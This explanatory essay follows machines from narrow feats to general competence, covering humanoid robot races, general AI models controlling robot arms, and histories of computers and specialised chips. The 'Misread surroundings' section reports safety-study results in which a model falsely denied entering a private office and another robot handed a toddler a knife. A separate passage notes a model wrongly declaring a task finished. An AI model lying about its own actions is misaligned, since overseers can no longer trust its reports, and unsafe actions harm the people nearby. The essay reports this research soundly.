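Tiangong Ultra crashed into a padded wall at the end of its first record run. After the 8.86-second run it hit the wall again and fell, with sparks flying from its waist, and it crashed once more after the final. On the opening day, one sprinting robot caught fire and a weightlifting robot ran into the judges' table, according to Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive*.

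The track was partly to blame for the crashes. If $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between the feet and the floor, a runner at speed $v$ needs at least

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2 \mu g}$$

to stop. Baptista gives Tiangong Ultra's mass as 75 kilograms and its top speed as more than 17 metres per second. With a very good grip ($\mu = 1$), it would need about 15 metres to stop, and the mat stood only several metres past the line, according to SBS. Even Bolt, who finished at about 12 metres per second, would have needed at least 7 metres. So the crashes alone don't prove that the robot can't brake. But Guo described braking as a major challenge, and said that future versions could be lighter, brake harder and adopt a safer posture.

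Recovery is a more serious weakness, because the robots depended on people before, during and after the races. Between rounds, repair crews worked on damaged sprinters while teams brought out spare machines. Earlier in development, Guo said, "Legs broke, waists broke." On the morning of the final, the team tried a newly trained running program that had worked repeatedly in trials, but it failed on the competition track. A person who can run on one track can run on another without retraining. Differences between individual robots also caused trouble.

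The half-marathon had similar limits. Support crews followed the robots along a dedicated course that the teams had mapped and rehearsed. Only 38 per cent of the entries, including Lightning, ran autonomously, and people steered the rest by remote control. Brooks called the race "a stupid publicity stunt" and compared it to the old races between horses and cars. Fern accepted that the robots were autonomous at this task, much as an early self-driving car could be at staying in its lane, but thought putting one in an unfamiliar, crowded market would have been more interesting.

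There is some evidence of progress away from the track. In an internal test in 2026, Omni, a smaller robot from Tiangong Ultra's makers, climbed from the first floor of their headquarters to the 17th. Stairs are harder than a running track but still very regular, so a hillside or a pile of rubble would better test how robots handle rough ground, where animals had their largest lead in 2024.

### Range, agility and robustness in 2026

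Robots now run faster in a straight line and jump higher than people, which is part of what Burden and colleagues called agility. They have also run a 1,500-metre race inside an arena, which includes bends, so they can follow a gentle curve at speed. They have not overtaken people at making sharp turns, stopping suddenly or dealing with obstacles. Jamkrajang told AsiaOne that nobody had yet seen a robot slow down because it had decided not to run into something.

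The fastest animals still outrun legged robots, even in a straight line. Tiangong Ultra reportedly reaches about 61 kilometres an hour, while ostriches, which also run on two legs, and the fastest racehorses reach about 70. In 2012 a cheetah named Sarah ran 100 metres in 5.95 seconds at an event organised by Cincinnati Zoo, so she would have finished more than two and a half seconds ahead of the robot.

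Robots have run a half-marathon faster than people, but they cannot yet travel as far unaided. Raibo2, a four-legged robot from KAIST, ran a marathon in 4 hours, 19 minutes and 52 seconds on one battery charge, as Krywko reports in *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human*. Spektrum's *4 Stunden und 19 Minuten* adds that it had energy left at the finish. Raibo2 averaged more than four times Ranger's speed, though over a shorter distance. An ultramarathon runner goes several times as far as Raibo2 did, with food and rest, and a migrating caribou covers thousands of kilometres in a year while finding its own food.

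Robots are still less robust than people and other animals, and the first obstacle in the 2024 review still applies. A race gives engineers a time to lower, and Tiangong Ultra's team could retrain the robot overnight to lower it. Nobody has an equally simple measure of how well a robot copes with a damaged leg, a heavy load or an unfamiliar street. Jonathan Hurst, who created Cassie with Fern and others, later co-founded Agility Robotics. The company has spent much of the past two years getting its humanoid, Digit, to operate safely in a warehouse.

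## General-purpose models in control of robots, 2023 to 2026

A controller that has learned to sprint can't pick up a sock, which requires interpreting an instruction, finding the sock in a camera image and moving a gripper to it. By 2022, language models could help with interpreting instructions. Google's SayCan used one to break a request, such as cleaning up a spill, into small steps. But as Williams (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, SayCan needed other software to turn each step into movement, which proved to be the bigger obstacle.

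### Two ways to connect a model to a robot

In 2023 another Google team got one model to produce the movements as well. The team took a language model that could already interpret pictures and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The result, RT-2, was the first vision-language-action model, meaning a model trained on robot data to turn camera images and instructions directly into robot movements. If $o_t$ is the camera image at one moment of a demonstration, $\ell$ is the instruction and $a_t$ is the demonstrated movement, training reduces

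$$L = -\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid o_t, \ell)$$

This is much like the formula for pre-training a language model, with movements in place of words. RT-2 even output its movements as text, a short string of numbers for the gripper's position and rotation.

The largest version of RT-2 ran on four chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second. Later designs added a faster part. In the first Helix model, which the company Figure announced in February 2025, a large network interpreted the scene several times a second and a much smaller one sent commands to the robot's upper body 200 times a second.

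When a robot has learned by copying demonstrations, a small error puts it in a position that no demonstrator was ever in, so its next movement is likely to be worse. New tasks and surroundings also tend to require new demonstrations, which people have to record.

A general-purpose model can control a robot without any of this training. Espinola, Zhang and Xiang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Action*, describe a typical arrangement for a simulated arm:

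1. The model receives the instruction, one picture from a fixed camera, another from the robot's wrist, and 12 numbers that describe the gripper's position and state.
2. It replies with a target position and rotation, says whether the gripper should be open or closed, and explains its choice in a sentence or two.
3. A simple controller moves the gripper towards the target in a straight line, at 20 commands a second.
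4. The model receives new pictures and chooses again, up to 80 times.

*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) calls this direct control. General models can also write programs that drive the robot, or give broader instructions and leave the details to other software. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested several such levels of control on robots including a simulated humanoid and a real four-legged robot. A success is weaker evidence of the model's own ability when other software does more of the work.

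### The specialists, and Helix 2.5 in 30 homes

The best specialist models of 2025 could already control robots in unfamiliar homes. In April, the American company Physical Intelligence showed robots running its model π0.5 tidying kitchens and bedrooms not in its training data. A successor, announced in November, also learned from its own attempts. In one test, a robot running the new model folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

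Figure ran a larger test in September 2026, using its Helix 2.5 model to control its humanoid robot, Figure 03. The company's chief executive, Adcock (2026), wrote that it had rented 30 homes in the Bay Area and that the robots were working there "without any new training".

According to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from Tencent's technology news service 腾讯科技, the robot's three jobs were to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, make a bed, and fold towels and put them in a basket. Figure gave no marks for partial success, so the robot failed if it left one toy on the floor or if a person intervened for safety. It succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 per cent, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿.

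Adcock's phrase "without any new training" applies to the homes and objects. Helix 2.5 had trained on all three jobs in other places, and Figure used a separately adapted version of the model for each job. So the test measured whether a known skill carries over to a new place. That is an important part of general competence, but the test left out another part, the ability to take on a new job.

As a control, Figure trained a second model with the same design and task data, but without first training it on Index, the company's large collection of recorded human behaviour. That model succeeded in only 9 per cent of trials. No single test task made up more than 1.9 per cent of Index, so the improvement probably came from broad experience of how people handle things. Figure designed and ran the test itself, although it says the evaluation was blind.

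### The surprise of September 2026

Two weeks before Figure's announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model that did very well at research mathematics. Its launch videos showed office work and 3D modelling, but no robots. The following week Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected it to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Its fifth attempt was strikingly good.

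Astra was also briefly the top-rated model on RoboDojo, a set of manipulation tests, ahead of specialist models such as π0.5. Earlier general models had mostly given robots high-level instructions, while Astra could choose the gripper's exact positions. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams that "currently it's not very useful", but that its abilities had "kind of shocked people".

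The robotics company XDOF measured how quickly such models were improving. Its Ember-0 test has 16 tasks for a real two-armed robot, including handling a crisp without crushing it and tilting a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 量子位 (QbitAI), says that XDOF repeated each task 30 times. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 19.6 per cent, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2 per cent.

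The improvement was spread across many tasks. The largest gain was in picking up bread with tongs, where success rose from 10 to 90 per cent, but this adds only 5 points to the average across 16 equally weighted tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt. No model had succeeded at the T-shirt task in 143 earlier valid attempts.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many such tests into one rating. If one model's rating is $\Delta$ points above another's, the odds that it gets the higher score on the same test are

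$$\text{odds} = 10^{\Delta/400}$$

GPT-6.2 Astra is rated about 800 points above π0, the best model of October 2024, which gives it odds of about 100 to 1 of beating π0. The leading model's odds doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026. A model can have high odds of beating another even when both fail most of the time. On RoboDojo's real robots, the best language model completed one in ten of the hardest tasks. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, calculates that a year at the recent pace would raise this to nine in ten. The calculation extrapolates from less than three months of results, and two models released eight days apart account for much of the rise.

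Playground also believes that AI companies have begun to train their newest models specifically for robots. Among earlier language models, skill at robot control closely followed skill at programming, but GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points higher than its programming scores predict. This evidence is indirect, and it concerns the models of November more than the original Astra. If Playground is right, these models are general in roughly the same way as Google's 2025 olympiad model, which had broad training first and some specialist practice afterwards.

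### Why the tests disagree

Astra's success rate varies widely from test to test. LIBERO-10 is a set of ten household tasks for a simulated arm, most of which involve two objects or several steps. Espinola and colleagues gave each of six general models 100 attempts at each of three levels of reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 44 per cent. Google's Gemini-4 Argon scored 43 per cent, but the difference isn't meaningful with so few attempts. At its highest effort, Astra put the cream cheese and the butter in a basket ten times out of ten. But in 180 combined attempts at each task, no model put two mugs on the correct plates, or put a mug on a plate and a pudding to the right of the plate.

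Specialist models trained on LIBERO's own demonstrations score above 90 per cent on the same ten tasks. Yet Du and colleagues found that Astra easily outperformed π0.5 and another robot model on a range of tests. The results are compatible because Du and colleagues let none of the models train for the tasks. Developers normally adapt a specialist to a job before they use it, so this rule removes its main strength. The rule is fair for comparing general competence, which excludes retraining for each task, but the adapted specialist is the relevant comparison for a factory manager who wants one job done well.

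The controller, the software between the model and the robot, also affects the score. In the LIBERO-10 test, the gripper had moved on average only 64 to 72 per cent of the commanded distance by the model's next observation. Some of the failures therefore came from the controller, although a better model might have learned to compensate for the shortfall.

*MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the model more support. One copy proposes short moves, such as 12 millimetres forward, while other copies plan the task, watch for mistakes and check the result. With a small, fast model, the system succeeded in 66.7 per cent of attempts at another group of LIBERO tasks, and a stronger general model raised that to 83.3 per cent. On a real arm, the system with the small model averaged 95 per cent success, including some trials in which people disturbed the scene.

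*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes the test with the widest range of skills, in which models controlled a simulated humanoid. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten tasks and could keep whatever notes and programs it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, including every attempt at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part to a cart on a conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without knocking a package, but nearly all of them failed at the dishwasher task. In 90 attempts, only five dishes ended up in the rack.

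| Test | Robot | General model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ember-0 | Two real arms | GPT-6.2 Astra | 41.2% |
| LIBERO-10 | Simulated arm | GPT-6 Astra | 44% |
| Shorter LIBERO tasks, with MotorMind | Simulated arm | GPT-6 Sol | 83.3% |
| Ten tasks after practice | Simulated humanoid | GPT-6.2 Astra | 61% |
| RoboDojo's hardest tasks | Real robots | Best language model | About 10% |

### Grasping and fine contact

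Because a success rate doesn't show which movement went wrong, Du and colleagues made GPT-6 Astra state the purpose of each movement, for example to close the gripper around a cup. A second copy of Astra then used pictures taken before and after the movement to judge whether it had achieved that purpose. On 400 actions that people had also labelled, the second copy agreed with them 79 per cent of the time. Agreement rose above 90 per cent after the labellers reconsidered the disputed cases, but they had seen the model's explanations by then, so the lower figure is the safer estimate.

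Across 12 sets of tests, Astra often recovered from its mistakes. Half of its successful attempts included at least one failed movement, and it eventually corrected 58 per cent of all failed movements. Attempts with one or two failed movements succeeded 40 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for attempts with none. This ability to recover is an advance on models that copy demonstrations, whose errors tend to accumulate.

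Grasping was the most common point of failure in ordinary tabletop work. Three in five failed grasps went wrong as the gripper closed, usually because it was slightly too high or too far to one side. In nearly one in ten "failed grasps", Astra moved an empty gripper, apparently without detecting that it had dropped the object. When a task required a tight fit, such as pushing a plug into a socket, Astra usually grasped the object but could not align it to the millimetre using cameras alone. It recovered from only about a third of these alignment failures, and further attempts did not help.

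Du and colleagues also report that choosing the wrong object accounted for only 0.2 per cent of Astra's failed movements, but this figure counts only movements that contradicted the model's own stated purpose. If a model mistook ketchup for soup and picked up the ketchup in line with its stated plan, the error would not be counted. In the LIBERO-10 test, Claude Opus 5.5 did put a ketchup bottle in the basket instead of the soup, and then reported that the task was finished. Li and colleagues also list choosing the wrong object among the main causes of their system's remaining failures.

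### Delay and cost

On Ember-0, GPT-6.2 Astra took an average of 10.1 seconds to choose each group of movements, down from 15 for its predecessor. The arm can't adjust its movement while it waits for the model, so a slip that a person would correct without noticing can undo several minutes of work.

Simulations can hide this problem because they can pause while the model decides. In the LIBERO-10 test, each decision produced about 11 commands, or roughly half a second of movement. If every decision took 10 seconds, a real arm would move only about 5 per cent of the time.

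A smaller model responds faster but makes more mistakes. On 240 questions about what a robot should do next and whether its last action had worked, Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra was right 73 per cent of the time and took 8.7 seconds per question, while the small model in MotorMind was right 52 per cent of the time and took 0.28 seconds. One compromise is to let a large model plan while a small one on the robot controls its movements. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that robots would probably need a small local model anyway in case the internet connection failed.

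The large models are also expensive. At its highest effort, Astra cost about $7 per attempt on LIBERO-10, or $16 per success. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded less often, in 33 per cent of attempts, but cost about $5 per success. On RoboDojo's hardest tasks, the best language model took about 30 minutes and cost $115 per completed task. Most of that was spent on failed attempts, because the model succeeded only once in ten attempts, each taking about 3 minutes and costing about $12. A more reliable model would therefore be much cheaper per completed task, even at the same price per attempt.

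### Misread surroundings

A model that misreads a picture in a chat gives a wrong answer, but if it controls a robot, the same mistake may lead it to hand a child the wrong object. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the situations were described in writing, but they often failed to understand their surroundings when they had to control a simulated robot in the same situations. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the smaller models, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

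In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office even though it knew or suspected that it had done so. This result is harder to attribute to poor vision, because better cameras would not correct a false report.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to provoke failures and warn that the rates don't predict how often such failures would happen in real homes. The comparison between text and robot is still informative because the situations were the same. A model's good behaviour in conversation is weak evidence that it will behave well when it controls a robot. The LIBERO-10 results show a related problem, since in about a fifth of the failed attempts the model stopped because it wrongly judged the task to be finished.

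### Brooks's argument about touch

In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks argued that humanoids would not become dexterous by training largely on videos of people, as companies such as Figure and Tesla were planning. Human hands depend heavily on touch, and videos don't show how hard a finger presses or when something starts to slip. In an experiment Brooks described, a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to pick up and light a match. He also argued that machine learning had succeeded with speech, pictures and text because engineers had spent decades working out how to record that material and which parts of it to keep, and that nobody had done this for touch.

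The results of 2026 count against the strongest reading of this argument. GPT-6.2 Astra tied a knot, spread out a T-shirt and got better at moving a crisp without crushing it, using a robot with no sense of touch. Index, the kind of human data that Brooks doubted would be enough, raised Helix's success rate sixfold. Helix is the less clear case, because Figure 03 has touch sensors in its fingertips. Researchers also now collect some touch data, since two of the test sets that Du and colleagues used were built to combine touch with vision.

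But the failures are mostly where Brooks would expect them. Cameras can show the shape of a T-shirt well enough for a robot to spread it out, while the gripper often hides the last millimetre of a plug's path into a socket. In the match experiment, a person with numb fingers can still light the match, but only slowly and clumsily, much as the best general models handle objects. The evidence so far suggests that robots can do many household tasks without touch, but will need it, or much better vision, to do them at a human pace. Better depth perception alone could prevent some of the missed grasps, so the lack of touch probably explains less of the present gap than Brooks thought.

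### Laundry as a whole job

Washing machines long ago took over the hardest physical part of laundry by moving it into a drum, which is about as structured as an environment can be. People still gather, sort and load the clothes, then take them out, dry them, fold them and put them away.

Robot builders have given most of their attention to folding laundry. In 2010 a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, folded 50 out of 50 unfamiliar towels but took about 25 minutes on each. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* explains that there is no single correct place to hold a towel, and that a small slip of a finger can make it bunch up or fall. By 2026 Helix could fold unfamiliar towels in unfamiliar homes. Clothes are harder to fold than towels because they have sleeves and may be inside out.

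None of the models that Artificial Analysis tested finished with even one item of laundry in the drum, though loading the machine may sound easier than folding. The robot's three-fingered hands may be part of the reason, and a person steering it might have struggled too. In October 2025, the humanoid Neo took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher for a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, with a person controlling it remotely. Testers would have to let people steer the same robot through the same tasks to learn how much of the failure came from the robot's body and how much from the models.

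Failures also compound over a long job, as they did for the robot hand that turned a Rubik's cube. If laundry has eight steps and a robot completes each with Helix's 56 per cent reliability, it would finish the job about once in a hundred attempts. At 95 per cent per step, it would finish two times in three. Both figures would improve if the robot could notice and recover from mistakes, such as dropping a sock. It would also have to check pockets and keep wool out of a hot wash, which none of these tests covers.

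## Why narrow feats came first, and cases where they did not

General competence takes many skills, and a machine lacks it until it has the last of them, just as a robot that can do seven of laundry's eight steps still can't do the laundry. Narrow feats would therefore tend to come first even if all skills were equally hard.

Suppose that general competence needs 20 skills, that engineers start on all of them in year zero, and that progress on one doesn't help with the others. Each skill takes 50 years on average. The waiting times are exponential, which means that an unsolved skill is equally likely to fall in any given year, however long people have already worked on it. While $n$ skills remain, the average wait for the next is $50/n$ years, so the average dates of the first and last successes are

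$$T_{\text{first}} = \frac{50}{20} = 2.5, \qquad T_{\text{last}} = 50\left(\frac{1}{20} + \frac{1}{19} + \dots + \frac{1}{1}\right) \approx 180$$

Machines master ten of the skills within about 33 years, but the last one alone takes 50 years. Someone looking in year 100 at the two or three skills still missing might conclude that they were special, although in this example they are late only by chance.

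Now suppose that in year 70 somebody finds a method that works on every skill and cuts the average remaining wait for each from 50 years to 2. About five skills are left by then, since $20\,e^{-70/50} \approx 4.9$. Machines would master the last of them roughly $2(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{5}) \approx 4.6$ years later, near year 75. A forecaster in year 70 who relied on the old pace would have expected that to take another 114 years. So a long lag in the past doesn't imply a long one ahead.

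The remaining five skills are finished quickly only if the shared method helps with all of them. If it doesn't help with one, that skill still takes 50 years on average, and the set is complete around year 120. In AI, broad pre-training is the obvious candidate for a shared method, and fine work by touch is plausibly the skill it doesn't help with. Real skills also overlap, which shortens the gap between the first and the last, and differ in difficulty, which usually lengthens it.

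### What builders could leave out

The arithmetic would produce a lag even if engineers attempted the same jobs as animals. In practice they attempted easier ones. They ran locomotives on rails and had factory arms handle parts that were always in the same place.

In *Cats' Paws and Catapults* (2000, first published in 1998), the biologist Steven Vogel compares human design with nature's. He points out that people build with right angles and wheels, while natural shapes are mostly rounded. He attributes many of the differences to size. Volume grows faster than surface area, so a large object has less surface relative to its volume. This helps a boiler, for example, because a steam engine as small as a mouse would lose most of its heat through its walls.

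Size also separates ships from swimming animals. *Against Biomimicry*, a blog post on the book, summarises Vogel's point that waves hold back small swimmers. A hull at the surface pushes up a wave, and once that wave is as long as the hull, going faster means climbing it. In deep water a wave of length $L$ travels at

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{g L}{2\pi}}$$

Hull speed is about 0.7 metres per second for a duck with a 33-centimetre hull and 22 for a 300-metre ship. The ship's hull speed is 30 times higher only because the ship is longer. Some machine records similarly show only that people build at sizes no animal reaches.

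Vogel didn't think natural design was generally better. According to Discover (1998), he objected to people admiring it without question, although some of it is very economical. Prairie dogs, for example, ventilate their burrows by raising one entrance above the other, so the wind drives air through.

Animals also have to build themselves. The biologist Michael LaBarbera's review of the book in American Scientist (1998) quotes Vogel on the oddity of cells as a manufacturing system "whose products are larger than its factories". Vogel thought composites such as bone suited a builder with so little information and coordination, because small changes in the mixture greatly change the material's properties.

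Vogel thought that animals would be better off with metal parts, which are tough because they bend before they break. LaBarbera replied that an animal has no way to hammer a bent tooth straight. A horse's teeth keep growing as they wear down, and a shark replaces its teeth, which is probably more useful than toughness. A metal tooth would be tougher than a natural one, but it would need outside repair, just as the sprinting robots in Beijing needed repair crews.

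Machines set records early because engineers could leave out requirements that animals have to meet. Building a general machine means restoring what was left out, which explains part of the later delay. Engineers also have to make the restored parts work together, which Burden and colleagues saw as the main obstacle for running robots.

### Choosing measures that machines win

Suppose a machine has only a 10 per cent chance of beating an animal on any given measure. Across 20 independent measures, it has an 88 per cent chance of winning at least one, since $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$, and practically no chance of winning all of them. If people write mainly about the wins, readers will hear of many superhuman machines and no general ones.

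Drawing up a list of feats before anyone knows the results reduces this bias. AI Impacts' list includes travelling quickly and height of structure, where machines do well, but also breathing and liver function. Machines are far from winning on every item. No robot as light as a honeybee has flown several kilometres under its own power, which is a narrow feat, yet general-purpose models already prove theorems. So only some narrow feats came before general ability.

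The selection of measures can't explain the whole pattern, however. Even if the measures had been chosen at random, machines would probably have led on speed, load and calculation by 1950, when none of them could cross an unfamiliar room. Careful selection would change the number of early wins much more than it would change the date of general competence.

### Buyers and scores

Many buyers want a machine for one job. A colliery owner who needed water pumped out of a mine had no use for an engine that could also navigate. A single-function machine is also easier to design, because the designer doesn't have to compromise between jobs.

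Sometimes, though, companies offered the general version first. In the 1910s, the Hamilton-Beach Company sold a "home motor" for $11.50 (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018, *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*). It attached to various hand-powered appliances a household already owned. A sewing machine with its own motor cost $35 in 1917, or 28 per cent of an average household's monthly income.

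Specialised motors replaced the home motor because powerful motors stayed expensive. The home motor delivered about 41 to 70 watts, according to 1919 advertisements. A modern hand-held fan runs on 4 watts and a blender on 1,400, so the same motor would be wasteful in the fan and too weak for the blender. Thompson and Spanuth argue that the home motor might have remained in use if motors had improved quickly enough for one cheap design to power both.

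Demand explains motors well, since manufacturers could build them either way, but it is a poor explanation for the absence of household robots. People paid servants to do housework for centuries and would presumably have bought a machine that could replace them.

Clear scores make machines easier to improve. A team can use race times or chess wins to judge which of two designs is better, and AlphaZero could train directly on its wins. If a lack of scores caused much of the delay in general competence, progress should speed up once somebody writes a good test. The rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 during 2026 fits this. But a test of unfamiliar games costs little to run many times, while Figure had to rent 30 homes to test three chores. If this explanation is right, machines should become generally competent on computers well before they do in houses.

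A better score can also reflect training that carries over to nothing else. A clear score therefore speeds up progress less than it seems to, because some of the improvement is limited to the test itself.

### How efficiently machines do single functions

Even on a single function, a machine may beat an animal only by using far more energy. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, made rough estimates comparing several devices with biological organs. He estimated that, for a given level of performance, the device typically needs 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as the organ, with manufacturing costs worse by a further 100 to 10,000 times. *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022) reproduces his table of estimates.

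| Artefact | Measure | Compared with evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Energy use | 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart | Energy use | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Solar panel | Efficiency | 10 times better |
| Solar panel | Time to repay its cost | 10,000 times worse |
| Chemical energy storage | Time to repay its cost | 100 times worse |
| Nvidia V100 chip | Calculations per unit of energy | 10 to 100 times worse |
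| Nvidia V100 chip | Energy to manufacture | 10,000 times worse |
| Light detector | Overall performance for its power | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |
| Locomotion | Energy use | 100 times worse |

The dialysis row shows how the method works. A dialysis machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts for about 10 hours a week, or roughly 170 watts on average. Christiano guessed that kidneys use half a watt, because they make up about 0.5 per cent of the mass of a body that uses 80 watts. That gives a factor of about 340, which the table rounds up to 1,000. But kidneys use much more energy for their mass than average tissue. Physiologists attribute about 8 per cent of a resting body's energy use to them, or around 6 watts, which would cut the factor to below 30.

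For manufacturing, Christiano counted the energy stored in an organ's fat and protein, about 1.5 kilocalories per gram for a kidney. For artefacts, he mostly converted the price into energy at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, so $1,000 worth of dialysis machine became 20,000 kilowatt-hours. But a price also covers wages, patents and profit. He thought the conversion might overstate evolution's advantage by up to ten times, and the solar panel suggests that he was about right. When its manufacturing energy is estimated from its price, a panel takes 4,000 days to recoup it, compared with half a day for the fastest-growing water plants. Studies that add up the energy actually used to make a panel usually find that it generates that much in one or two years, which reduces the gap from 8,000 times to around 1,000.

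Christiano had little confidence in the manufacturing figures and said he would have liked a more representative sample. Several of his worked examples put the manufacturing gap at 10,000 to a million times, well above his own summary. He also gave no calculation for locomotion, where the Cornell biped had already matched a person's cost of transport in 2005 and even Asimo was only about 16 times worse.

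Estimates of how much more energy-efficient the brain is than a computer depend heavily on how much the brain computes. Christiano assumed $10^{15}$ operations a second on 20 watts. The V100, a chip from 2017, delivered about $5 \times 10^{13}$ on 300 watts, which made the brain 300 times more efficient before he adjusted for differences such as numerical precision. Alexander cites a range of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ for the brain, and that range alone would put the factor anywhere from 3 to 30,000.

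The gap also changes quickly. Christiano noted that a cheap processor in 2000 performed $5 \times 10^8$ operations a second on 20 watts. By the same calculation, the brain was then 2 million times more efficient, compared with 300 times in 2017. Alexander objected similarly that solar power had been several orders of magnitude worse than nature a few decades earlier and might be better a few decades later. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a forum discussion from about December 2025, a participant who defends such comparisons still calls the support for a constant gap "very small and fragile" and suggests repeating the estimates for 2000 or 1950, a check that the computing figures fail.

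The estimates therefore support the claim that machines often match a biological function in absolute terms while using much more energy or money, but they don't establish "two to three orders of magnitude" as a law. Most of the manufacturing gap reflects another requirement dropped for machines, since an animal has to grow its own organs from food. Each row covers only one job, so the rows give no evidence about when a machine can do many.

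### Computers became general almost at once

Computing is a poor example of narrow machines coming before general ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*, the first working general-purpose digital computer was the Z3, which Konrad Zuse had running in Berlin in 1941. It was slow because it used mechanical switches. Colossus, the electronic machine that British codebreakers used against a German cipher, came later and was much narrower.

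The British Post Office built the first Colossus at the end of 1943. In *Colossus and Programmability*, Haigh and Priestley (2018) concluded from wartime documents that it was neither programmable nor a computer, though people often call it the first programmable electronic computer. The only arithmetic it did was counting, and its users could change the settings but not the basic sequence of operations.

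Four and a half years later, on 21 June 1948, a small machine at the University of Manchester, known as the Baby, ran a 17-instruction program from its own electronic memory. It reached the right answer after 52 minutes and 3.5 million calculations, according to the University of Manchester's *How a 70-year-old ‘Baby’ changed the face of modern computing* (2018). *Modern Baby*, an article on the history of chips, adds that engineers had converted ENIAC to work in a similar way slightly earlier.

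The mathematician Max Newman, who founded the Manchester laboratory, explained in 1948 how a computer can store its instructions as numbers. The memory is a row of numbered "houses", each holding a number, and some of those numbers are orders. In his example, the order 11, 13, 27, 4 makes the machine add the contents of houses 11 and 13 and put the sum in house 27, because 4 stands for "add". Other orders make the machine jump to a different place in the list if a result meets some condition, so it can repeat steps or choose between them. To give the machine a new job, a person only has to change the numbers in the houses.

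Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that one machine of this general kind could carry out any calculation a person could do by following fixed rules. Generality also didn't require a bigger machine. The Baby had about 550 valves, the electronic switches of the time, while the first Colossus had about 1,600. The Baby was far too small for practical work, but adding memory made it more useful without changing the principle.

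The lag is much longer if counted from an earlier starting point. In 1822 Charles Babbage exhibited a small model of his Difference Engine, a machine for calculating mathematical tables. He later designed a general-purpose machine, the Analytical Engine, but never completed it. The Z3 came 119 years after the Difference Engine model. Both counts are defensible, and together they resemble the invented example. Progress was slow until engineers had a general design and reliable switches, and then general machines arrived within a few years of the special-purpose ones.

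A more serious objection is that a general computer isn't generally competent. The Baby could run any program that fitted in its memory, but a person had to write the program. General-purpose hardware arrived in the 1940s, but it took about 70 more years to build machines that could, even partly, take on new tasks without a new program. Computers are therefore a counterexample to the claim that general devices must lag far behind specialised ones, but they don't show that general competence arrives quickly.

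### Specialised chips came back later

When the Japanese company Busicom wanted chips for a calculator in 1969, Intel built a general-purpose processor and programmed it to work as a calculator, rather than designing chips that could only calculate. The 4004, released in 1971, was the first commercial single-chip processor. For about three decades, most specialised chips could not compete with its successors.

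Thompson and Spanuth explain this by the speed at which universal chips improved. If a specialised chip starts out $s$ times faster and universal chips improve by a fraction $r$ each year, they catch up after

$$t = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1 + r)}$$

The performance per dollar of general-purpose chips rose 48 per cent a year from 2000 to 2004, so a tenfold lead over them would have lasted about six years. At the 8 per cent rate of 2008 to 2013, the same lead would last 30 years.

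This simple formula ignores the cost of designing a chip, which is spread over however many the company makes. The 2021 version of *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* includes that cost. At the faster rate of improvement, a specialised chip with a 100-fold speed advantage paid off only if the company made about 83,000 of them, compared with 15,000 at the slower rate. For a chip that was only twice as fast, the number fell from about a million to 81,000.

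Graphics processors were the most successful specialised chips. They run at about a third of the speed of a universal processor but do roughly 100 times as many calculations at once, which happens to suit neural networks. In 2018, for the first time, new entries on the list of the world's 500 biggest supercomputers got more of their performance from specialised processors than from universal ones.

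Chips have since become more specialized. In June 2026, OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled OpenAI's first chip for running AI models, after nine months of development (Shilov, 2026, *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*). In August, the chipmaker AMD announced that it was buying Taalas, a Toronto company that builds a single AI model into the circuits of each chip (Lilly, 2026, *AMD Buys Startup Taalas To Bake AI Models Straight Into Silicon*).

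Taalas's first chip runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. The chip produces almost 17,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second on about 200 watts, according to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026). Anything beyond a small adjustment to the model requires a new chip. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 says in *失业小哥7000行代码，复刻了AMD重金收购的AI芯片！* (2026) that Taalas can get a new chip made in as little as two months. Leading AI companies release new models every few months, so even two months could be too slow for customers who want the best one.

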